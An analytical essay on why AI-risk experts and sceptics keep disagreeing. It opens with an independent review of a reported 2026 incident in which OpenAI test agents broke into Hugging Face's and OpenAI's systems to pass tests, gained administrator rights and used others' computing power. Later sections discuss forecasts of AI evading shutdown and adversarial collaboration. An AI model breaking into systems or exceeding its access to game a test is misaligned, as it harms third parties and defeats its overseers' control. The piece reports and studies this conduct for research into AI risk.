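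The reviewers checked whether anything important was missing from their collection by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the transcript each came from. The results suggested that the agents in the collection had sent well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. A check like this is stronger evidence than a general assurance from OpenAI. But the reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or test the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

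| Claim | Grounds for believing it |
|---|---|
| Someone broke into Hugging Face's systems in July | Hugging Face's own records |
| About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part | Wijk and colleagues' analysis of records from OpenAI |
| The records were nearly complete | The sample of 100 messages |
| OpenAI had removed nothing from the transcripts | OpenAI's assurance, and no sign of removals that the reviewers noticed |
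| Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July | OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI has deactivated the main model | OpenAI's account |

OpenAI also decided which dates the review would cover, and agreed with the reviewers on seven questions. These did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The omitted questions may be the most important ones for the larger dispute about AI risk. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims, so their findings do not confirm it.

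Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process, so the reviewers gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up the other 5% or so of the agents involved. The model missed a large amount of data in one case and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. Anyone who accepts their account of why the agents acted as they did is therefore also trusting, to some extent, a model that took part.

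Conflicts of interest also remained. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, whereas the reviewers' private report had over a hundred. The reviewers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

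A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for these "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted a neutral body to have the same access and editorial independence as the officials who investigate American plane crashes. More access would meet that objection, but it would not satisfy a sceptic who thinks that people in AI safety have an agenda. Such a sceptic will not find METR and Redwood neutral, because both exist largely to study dangers from advanced AI.

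METR concluded that companies should log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. If so, one leaky test environment at OpenAI does not fully explain the incidents, though several companies could have made similar mistakes.

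### The 2023 crux

Sceptics often say that a demonstration of danger would persuade them more than a theoretical argument. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in which eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The institute also asked them which events by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the question that would do most to bring the two groups closer was about an evaluator's verdict, but its answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

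The question was whether ARC Evals (now called METR) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". METR investigated a serious incident in 2026, but not to answer this question, and neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI treats the question as resolved.

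The condition about resources comes closest to being met. The agents gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems and the use of other people's computing power. A strict judge might still ask whether the agents could have obtained enough resources to keep running without OpenAI.

The July findings do not establish the other two conditions. The review's main findings do not include agents copying themselves. New agents kept joining the group, but OpenAI had launched them as part of the test. Nor did the agents show that they could avoid being switched off. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. OpenAI says agents kept breaking into its own systems until about 19 July, which suggests that they went unnoticed for a while, not that they defeated an attempt to stop them.

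However, the question is what models can do, and the July agents were trying to pass a test, not to copy themselves or survive. An agent that doesn't attempt something may still be able to do it. So the intrusion isn't evidence either way, and an evaluator would need to test for these abilities directly.

Another of the 2023 questions was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems, costing at least $10 million to develop, after the system had shown "power-seeking behavior". The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance of happening by 2030. This question may be nearer to a yes, because OpenAI did deactivate the main model after the attack. Whether that counts depends on what the model cost to develop and on whether breaking into other people's systems to pass a test is power-seeking. The sceptics would probably dispute that it counts, and they would have some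 reason to.

### Whether demonstrations have moved the sceptics

The participants in the 2023 study were anonymous, and the sceptics who have spoken publicly since July are mostly other people. LeCun was still unworried in October, but he never promised that a METR finding would change his mind. Gowers has become more worried because of arguments he has thought through, not because of an incident. The AI Impacts survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel cannot show whether the intrusion changed experts' views, because both gathered their answers before it happened.

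The event that the 2023 sceptics named has not clearly happened, so it would be unfair to accuse them of breaking their word. Even if an evaluator did find all three abilities, the median sceptic would raise the estimated risk from about 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the concerned group's estimate. If a developer shut down a power-seeking system, the median sceptic would raise it only to 0.2%.

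One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, explained in advance why even a yes to the main question might not worry him much. The AI might have the abilities "only barely", or show them in a test but never outside one, and the answer could be yes without the AI harming anyone. He also expected a yes to make people work harder on safety. Some concerned participants agreed on that last point, and said they would be reassured if evaluators were good enough to catch such abilities by 2030.

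The July attack removes some of James's reasons for calm, since it happened outside the test environment and harmed a real company. It may strengthen his expectation about the response, because OpenAI shut the model down and invited reviewers in. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may also affect what events they imagine behind a yes answer to a question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous pictures a system that resists powerful governments, while someone who doubts it pictures a case that only technically meets the question's wording. The two could therefore agree on a question in advance, get a yes answer, and still disagree about whether anything alarming had happened.

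## Does distrust explain the stalled exchange?

The idea that distrust keeps AI experts apart amounts to a short argument:

1. Concerned experts and sceptics differ in higher-order trust, because they rely on different people, institutions and methods.
2. This difference leads them to infer different things from the same evidence.
3. Exchanges of technical evidence leave the difference untouched.
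4. Exchanges of technical evidence therefore stall.

Other explanations don't involve distrust. Sceptics may not know the arguments. The two sides may have different theories of how AI will develop, mean different things by the same words, or want different things. Or they may keep disagreeing because nobody will find out for decades who is right.

### What supports the argument

There is decent evidence that the sides trust different methods. In the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help forecast the future. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that stories and improvised models, rather than evidence, underlie many recent claims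 that human-level AI is close.

The evidence that the two sides trust different people is weaker. LeCun has said that people in AI safety usually have an agenda, but he is one person, and many sceptics have never said publicly whom they distrust. A survey could ask both sides to rate the same sources and methods. If their ratings were similar, a difference in trust could not explain the stalled exchange.

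The example of Ann and Bob shows that two people can draw different conclusions from the same report because they trust its source differently. It is harder to show that this happens among AI experts. LeCun and many concerned experts read the July attack differently, but they already disagreed about AI, and that alone could explain the difference. To separate the two causes, researchers could give experts the same test report, tell half that it came from an AI company and half that it came from a sceptical academic, and compare how far each group's estimates moved. If the label made no difference, distrust of the source would not be affecting what experts infer.

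Technical exchanges can change how much people trust a laboratory. Bob's trust in the laboratory fell from 10% to 1.5% because of what it reported. Trust can also rise. When the METR and Redwood reviewers traced a random sample of 100 messages, they gave readers a reason to trust the records from OpenAI more. The argument that distrust stalls the exchange requires only that technical exchanges seldom bring the two sides' trust closer together. That is plausible, because people arguing about a test result rarely ask what would make the other person trust the tester. But nobody seems to have measured trust before and after such an exchange.

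Even if all of this is true, distrust may be a minor cause. Bob would still have finished far below Ann if he had trusted the laboratory as much as she did, and his distrust of it does not explain why he started so low.

### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Many sceptics may be unworried because they have never encountered the arguments for worry. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He received 111 responses. Respondents rated their familiarity with four machine-learning concepts and four AI safety concepts, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

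Field found two clusters of opinion. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that the field overstates catastrophic risks and that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves. In the opposite cluster, people who believed advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself also tended to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These correlations between answers do not sort the respondents into two camps. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth agreed with both.

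Many respondents did not know basic terms from AI safety. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that some intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, would be useful to AI systems with very different final goals. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew less were less worried. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew about it, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

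Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. He calls the link strong, but it looks weak in his figures. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Even a few safety researchers in the sample would produce some correlation, because they know the terms and are worried. Only seven of them seem to have answered those questions, since their average scores all look like whole numbers divided by seven. Some respondents also accepted the idea without knowing its name, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

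Field also tried to change respondents' minds. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were an argument about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about new technologies by Bill Joy, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. This was a weak test, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey.

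In comments on the passages, one respondent wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events," and another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. These readers seem to have understood the argument but rejected the kind of evidence behind it, as one would expect if the sides trust different methods. But respondents generally found the passages plausible and convincing, and distrust cannot explain why someone would find an argument convincing and keep the same opinion. Some of them may have already agreed with the arguments.

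The 2023 collaboration is a much better test of whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement. Its sceptics worked for a median of 80 hours, could summarise the other side's arguments well, and barely changed their estimates. They were few, and most were superforecasters, so they cannot represent machine-learning researchers who have never looked into the subject. Unfamiliarity may well explain why some of those researchers give low estimates, but it does not explain disagreement that persists after both sides have understood each other's arguments.

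### Different theories of what AI will do

Two people can also know and trust the same evidence and still have different theories of what AI will do. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where such theories diverge. They drew on episodes 1 to 493 of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Prominent people in AI give interviews on the podcast that often last two or three hours.

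Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary down into conclusions and the premises that support them. At each stage, DeepSeek and Claude worked separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models also supplied premises that a speaker seemed to take for granted, and about three-quarters of the conclusions needed at least one of these.

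The models assigned every premise to one of five types:

- A *factual* premise is about the present or the past. LeCun claims, for instance, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.
- A *forecast* is about the future, like his claim that superintelligence will emerge gradually.
- A *causal* premise is about what leads to what, like his claim that making AI systems better also makes them more controllable.
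- A *definitional* premise is about what a term means or covers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, equates such control with building a perpetual safety machine.
- An *evaluative* premise is about what is good or bad, like the investor Ray Dalio's unstated assumption that unequal education is a serious harm.

On existential risk, the guests had reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Koçak and colleagues paired the opposing arguments, leaving out pairs in which both conclusions came from the same person, which gave them 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as true conflicts, meaning that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The models then listed the incompatible premises in each pair and identified the *root* differences, which do not depend on any other difference between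 the two speakers.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed on seven points, but only three of these disagreements were fundamental: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. The other four all followed from the first.

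Koçak and colleagues compared each premise type's share of the root differences with its share of all the premises in the two arguments (the base rate). If disagreements fell on premises at random, the two shares would be about the same.

| Type of premise | Share of root differences | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
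| Definitional | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Opponents therefore disagree mostly about how AI works and what it will do, and about facts only half as often as expected. The excess of causal and forecast differences is too large to be a coincidence of which conclusions the guests reached. Taken at face value, the result supports the simple explanation that people keep disagreeing about AI because they have different models of the world, and discussing test results seldom addresses the points on which those models differ.

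These results call for caution. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they checked whether the arguments matched the summaries, not the later judgements about which premises conflict and which differences are roots. Koçak and colleagues had also rewritten their instructions to the models after an earlier round of checking, and the second round used the same thirty summaries. Most of these guests were also not talking to each other. In a real conversation, some of their differences might have disappeared and others might have come up.

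The study also cannot show whether distrust matters, because none of its five types covers trust in a source or a method. The models instead split the investor Marc Andreessen's standard of evidence across three of the types. Andreessen dismisses fears of extinction because, he argues, the arguments for them make no testable predictions. The models coded his point about testability as factual, his view that such arguments are closer to religion than to science as definitional, and his rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof as evaluative. When they compared him with Yudkowsky, they classed the root difference over testability as factual. Koçak and colleagues note that this dispute is partly about what kind of claim is admissible as evidence, and concede that their scheme does not separate such disputes from ordinary ones.

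Distrust could also explain some of the causal differences. Suppose Ann trusts a laboratory's experiments and so believes that training makes AI systems resist control, while Bob distrusts them and believes it does not. The models would record the causal difference between Ann and Bob, but not the difference in trust behind it. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

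But people can disagree about cause and effect without distrusting each other. Two engineers can accept the same measurements of a bridge and disagree about whether it would survive the worst flood in a century. Some of the disagreements about AI seem similar. In the 2023 collaboration, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Even people who trusted each other completely could differ this much if they disagreed about how quickly a capable AI would gain power over the world.

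### Talking past each other

In Toronto on 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a swing of three percentage points against it. That swing made LeCun and Mitchell the winners, but nearly two-thirds of the audience would still have supported the motion.

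A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. That does not follow from the vote, which showed a net swing of three points. If 10% had moved one way and 7% the other, the swing would have been the same, but 17% would have changed sides.

The speakers often argued about different things. LeCun suggested that there was no existential threat because people would solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to acknowledge the threat to solve it. Two doctors could give a patient with an infection the same prognosis and still disagree like this, one calling the infection harmless because antibiotics will cure it and the other calling it dangerous because it needs antibiotics. The motion didn't specify a date or a type of AI, yet much of the argument was about how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether large language models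 would lead to it. The speakers also kept moving from whether the threat exists to what governments should do about it. Mitchell argued that talk of extinction distracts people from bias and misinformation, but that could be true even if the threat is real.

A debate like this is a poor test of whether experts can learn from each other. The speakers were trying to win a vote, so they had little reason to concede a point or ask what an opponent meant.

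However, confusion cannot explain most of the dispute about extinction. If the two sides were mainly talking past each other, many of their conclusions would be compatible, but Koçak and colleagues found that 82% of the opposed pairs on existential risk truly conflicted. The figure was only 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effects on human relationships, where people more often talk past each other.

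The figure of 82% is probably somewhat too high, because Koçak and colleagues designed that step to miss as few conflicts as possible. In one case, the models classified the economist Paul Krugman's doubts about automation as contradicting the computer scientist Andrew Ng's complaint that talk of AI alignment distracts from job losses, although the two men were answering different questions. Still, definitions account for only about 4% of the root differences on existential risk. The participants in the 2023 collaboration also worked with a precise definition of existential catastrophe for eight weeks, and their views did not converge.

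### Values and motives

There is little sign that estimates of extinction risk differ because of values, though many other disputes about risk do turn on values, such as whether a dam's electricity is worth the damage to a valley. Evaluative premises made up 11.1% of the root differences that Koçak and colleagues found, below the base rate for such premises of 16.6%, and LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. In the 2023 collaboration, one sceptic wrote that policymakers should respond the same way to a 1% risk and a 25% risk because both are far too high.

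People often leave their values unstated, so a study of what they say could miss some of these disagreements. The models did infer some unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the evaluative ones. Field's survey gives some independent support. His respondents differed over whether AI systems might have welfare that people should care about, which is a moral question, but their answers had little to do with their opinions about risk. Values probably matter more when people decide what to do. For instance, someone who would hate to see a cure for cancer delayed may demand stronger evidence before agreeing to slow AI down.

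Motives are harder to study because people rarely admit to bad ones. If self-interest shaped opinions, people who make money from AI should worry less. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less often pessimistic. On a scale from 1 to 5, Field's industry respondents gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. But people's views on AI risk also affect whether they take jobs building AI or making it safe, so these figures would look much the same even if salaries had never affected anyone's beliefs.

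One of Field's results is hard to explain by self-interest. Industry respondents agreed least of any group that safety work slows progress and wastes time, averaging 1.86, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers. Both groups were tiny, so the order could be chance, but industry respondents should not have agreed least if they resented safety work.

Financial motives also cannot explain the scepticism of the superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration and have no obvious stake in AI. They may have wanted to protect their reputation for sober forecasts, just as some concerned experts may have wanted to stay in step with equally concerned colleagues. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much such pressures matter. Conflicts of interest can also prolong disagreement without biasing anyone if each side suspects the other of bias, but then the explanation is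 again distrust.

### The lack of feedback

People who forecast extinction by 2100 can't find out the next day whether they were right, as rain forecasters can, and in the meantime little happens that both sides would accept as a test. The best near-term question in the 2023 collaboration was expected to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction, so where they agreed, the outcomes can't be used to tell which side is right.

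This explanation is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to be ignorant, biased or acting in bad faith. It is also testable. If it is right, the two sides should move closer together as results come in on questions that resolve quickly, such as next year's scores on a test of AI's abilities, even if they never agree about 2100.

But a lack of feedback does not by itself prevent agreement. Aumann's two coin-tossers reach agreement without ever learning their coin's true bias, and AI experts could do the same without waiting for 2100 if they shared a prior and believed each other's estimates. The lack of feedback therefore explains why events have not settled the disagreement, but the failure of discussion to settle it needs another explanation.

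Distrust is one possible explanation, and a lack of feedback helps it last. Sceptics who doubt theoretical arguments about superintelligence would trust them more if they had a record of success, but the arguments are about systems that do not exist yet. For the same reason, concerned experts who doubt that base rates apply to superintelligence have no record of how well base rates predict it.

### How the explanations compare

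| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Each side discounts sources and methods that the other relies on | Sceptics doubted arguments with many steps; no measurement of experts' trust in sources |
| Unfamiliarity | Sceptics move once they know the arguments | Sceptics who could summarise the arguments barely moved |
| Different theories of AI | Opponents disagree about causes and forecasts more than about facts | Causes and forecasts made up 66% of root differences |
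| Talking past each other | Many opposed conclusions are compatible | 82% of opposed pairs conflicted |
| Values | Opponents disagree about which outcomes are good | Evaluations made up 11% of root differences |
| Motives | Opinions follow jobs and money | Industry was somewhat less worried; so were superforecasters without an obvious stake |
| Lack of feedback | The gap lasts until events settle it | The best near-term question should close about 5% of the gap |

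The simplest explanation for most of these observations is that people begin with different beliefs about how AI will develop, and nothing happens that would force either side to change them. This explanation does not show why eight weeks of conversation with well-informed opponents changed people's views so little. Anyone who regarded those opponents as peers had a reason to move some way towards them, whatever they thought of their opponents' theory of AI.

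Distrust could fill that gap, but it matters whether experts distrust one another or one another's methods. A sceptic may give little weight to long theoretical arguments, even from someone he trusts, without thinking that concerned experts are biased or incompetent. Most of the evidence from the 2023 collaboration is about methods. The evidence that experts also distrust one another personally comes mostly from public remarks like LeCun's, and the people who make such remarks may not be typical.

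Distrust of a method is also hard to separate from a different theory of AI. The sceptics in the collaboration tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the idea that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Each is both a belief about the world and a rule for choosing which past cases count as evidence.

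### Nobody seems to have measured experts' trust directly

No published study appears to have asked concerned experts and sceptics how far they trust particular sources, so the evidence for distrust is indirect. The closest to a measurement comes from the 2023 collaboration, in which one of the most informative questions for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants would take such a change as a sign of surprising news, though they may also want to agree with their peers. Either way, participants expected to follow people on their own side. Evidence of distrust would also require knowing how much they would move if people on the other side changed their minds.

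*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey that asked members of the public how far they trust AI companies, whether they trust the creators of large language models to put safety over profits, and whether they trust the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions. The question about profits would work well in a survey of experts, but the question about control could measure an expert's opinion about the risk instead of her trust. If she thinks nobody can control superintelligence, she would have to answer no, however honest and competent she thinks the company is.

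The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025 and found that people trust AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, this was mainly because many people worry that AI research has dangerous unintended consequences. These respondents' distrust therefore seems to result partly from worry about AI. Among experts, too, a correlation between distrust and opinions about risk would not show that the distrust came first.

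A better study would ask experts on both sides to rate METR, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI companies and the superforecasters on matters unrelated to extinction, such as whether they report their own mistakes. Months later, the researchers would show the same experts a new test result and record how much each expert's estimate of the risk changed. If the earlier ratings predicted these changes, even among experts who had started with the same estimate, that would be good evidence that distrust is a cause of the stalemate. If they didn't, presenting evidence through more trusted sources would be unlikely to help, and the two sides would do better to argue about how AI works.

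## Procedures in which opponents work together

Opponents can try to fix different problems in a stalled exchange by working together. In an adversarial collaboration, they design a test jointly so that neither can later call it rigged. In a double crux, they look for a claim that both their opinions depend on, so that they stop arguing about claims that would change nobody's mind. In a joint statement, they write down what they both believe, which can keep readers from exaggerating the dispute.

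### How adversarial collaboration began

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traces his interest in the method to an argument with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They had run a series of experiments on visual perception together but disagreed about the role of attention. Kahneman designed a new experiment, got Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory, and ran it. He got that result, but within minutes she found a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory. When she later designed a test of his view and the result went against it, he likewise found a way to reconcile the two.

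People seem to become cleverer when they have an unwelcome result to explain, which Kahneman calls the "15 IQ point benefit". Before an experiment, a theorist can explain away a possible bad result only by thinking of an extra assumption. This is hard, so she provisionally concedes that the result would count against her. Once she has the result, she can work backwards from it to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier, and she is sincere both when she concedes and when she revises.

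Kahneman later tried a more formal version with Ralph Hertwig, a critic of his work, and Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) studied a well-known error about Linda, a fictional woman who is outspoken and cared deeply about social justice as a student. One group estimates how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and another estimates how many are bank tellers and feminists. The second group often gives a higher number, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

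Kahneman thought people make this error because Linda resembles their idea of a feminist. Hertwig thought some of them misread "and", which can also join two separate groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the ambiguity, and predicted that the error would disappear. Kahneman accepted the phrase but predicted that the error would remain. These were the average estimates:

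| Experiment | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Participants also judged one other group | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2. Participants judged nothing else | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3. Participants also ranked and judged five other groups | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed the second, which came out as he had predicted, and Kahneman proposed the third, which favoured Kahneman again. Kahneman declared that the first and third experiments conclusively refuted the ambiguity theory. Hertwig replied that the theory explained the second well and that it was too early to dismiss it elsewhere. They still disagreed when they published, though each had conceded something. They had also found that the other groups on the list had an effect neither of them had expected.

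In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with 1,032 people. They found the error for Linda but not for a second fictional character, James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation. FORRT's database of replications records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* Outsiders made some progress on a question the original opponents had left open.

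Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, the method's best-known users, called it new in their paper. Four months later they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001), because Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

### The rules

Mellers and colleagues drew up a protocol from their experience, including their mishaps. In outline, it recommends these steps:

1. Instead of writing a critique, propose a joint study. If the differences are deep, choose an arbiter whom both sides trust.
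2. Agree on a first experiment. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and explains how it would interpret results it does not expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. If the sides dispute unpublished data, repeat that study first.
4. Accept in advance that the first experiment will settle nothing, and let each side propose one more.
5. Publish together. Where the sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, within a fixed length.
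6. Give the arbiter control of the data, and the right to publish with one side if the other withdraws.

They also advise working quickly, to deadlines, because delay breeds discord, and letting the arbiter have the final say on where to publish.

The second and fourth steps address the 15-point effect. A written prediction makes it harder for a theorist to misremember what she agreed to, and the extra experiment lets her use her hindsight legitimately. The sixth step protects each side from an opponent who withdraws after losing.

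Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock run the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania, which has a shorter set of rules. Opponents must describe each other's positions in a way the other side considers fair, design a test that both consider fair and capable of changing their minds, and publish the results jointly, whichever side they support. The first rule matters in the AI dispute because each side complains that the other caricatures it.

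Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, contacted 87 participants in 18 adversarial collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of the projects answered. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Most reported little or no conflict and rated the research above their other work. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

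None of the 29 said that the results favoured the opponent, and five complained that the opponent had not changed position enough. So if any of these projects had a clear winner, the losers either did not answer or did not think they had lost. Isch and colleagues suggest both possibilities. There may also have been few clear winners. One arbiter of several collaborations said the results tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

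Everyone who answered the survey had finished or nearly finished a project, so it shows little about collaborations that collapse. Willing participants are probably more open-minded than most, and people who fear losing can refuse. Kahneman once proposed a collaboration to two former friends who had attacked one of his papers. Both declined, one because he thought a controversy would be more interesting. Isch and colleagues recommend approaching less prominent supporters of a theory when its leading defenders won't take part.

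In the AI dispute, a sceptic who believes that people in AI safety have an agenda is unlikely to spend a year working with them. A more trusting sceptic might, and his approval of a test could reassure other sceptics, but only if they still trusted him afterwards. Kahneman's experience suggests that this trust could be hard to keep. He spent six or seven years writing a paper with Gary Klein, who admired the expert intuitions that Kahneman doubted, and both men had to overcome objections from their own camps.

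### Testing two theories of consciousness

The most elaborate recent collaboration concerned how the brain produces conscious experience. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness depends on how strongly a network influences itself, and the theory's supporters place consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, the brain becomes conscious of information when it broadcasts that information widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front, is central to this process.

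Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, two years before the results. Their co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading proponent of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who support its rival. The two sides and a group of neutral researchers had agreed on the predictions, what would count as a pass or fail, and how to interpret each outcome.

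The theorists then had to leave all data collection and analysis to neutral teams, who worked at two or three independent laboratories for each recording method. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers refined their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final test on the rest.

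| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The back is enough | The front must hold it too | Both held the type of image; the front mostly lacked its orientation |
| What happens while the image stays visible? | Activity at the back continues throughout | The front responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked duration; none of 655 at the front showed the predicted pair of responses |
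| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Front and back, briefly | On the agreed measure, neither prediction held |

Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results fit some predictions of each theory and challenge central claims of both. The agreed criteria left some room for judgement. The agreed measure of synchrony is sensitive to noise, so the researchers tried another. The second measure did find brief links between the front of the brain and the areas that recognise faces and objects, as the workspace theory predicts.

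Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the theorists could also give up their claims about where in the brain consciousness arises and still keep the core of their theories. The experiments tested the claims about location because the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test.

According to Kahneman's lecture, the Templeton Foundation, which was funding several such collaborations on consciousness, required the theorists to sign a promise to take unwelcome results seriously. He predicted that they would break it. The record since then is mixed. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that the consortium declined to give a verdict and that supporters of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. The protocol of 2001 expressly allows each side its own discussion, so this is not proof of bad faith. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major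 theory showdown* says the wider debate between theorists has sometimes been acrimonious, particularly in 2023. But Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have set out a further test of both theories, in monkeys and mice. Neither side had conceded, but people from both were willing to be tested again, and the paper's authors include Koch and Tononi as well as Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory.

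### What an AI version might look like

Suppose two AI experts disagree about the July attack on Hugging Face. The sceptic blames the faulty exercises, many of which the agents could not complete within the rules. The concerned expert thinks the same agents would break the rules in well-made exercises too. They could agree to run new exercises in a sealed simulation that includes an imaginary outside company, and give half the agents only tasks they can complete honestly. The sceptic might predict that fewer than 1% of those agents would attack the company, and the concerned expert that more than 10% would.

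In the second step of the protocol, each would say what they would think if they lost. The sceptic might say that the agents attacked because they could tell the company was imaginary. The concerned expert might say that the agents behaved well because they could tell that someone was testing them. Both excuses rely on the same weakness in the design, which is that the agents might recognise the simulation. The arbiter could therefore ask for a more realistic simulation, or for a way to check what the agents believed, before the experiment.

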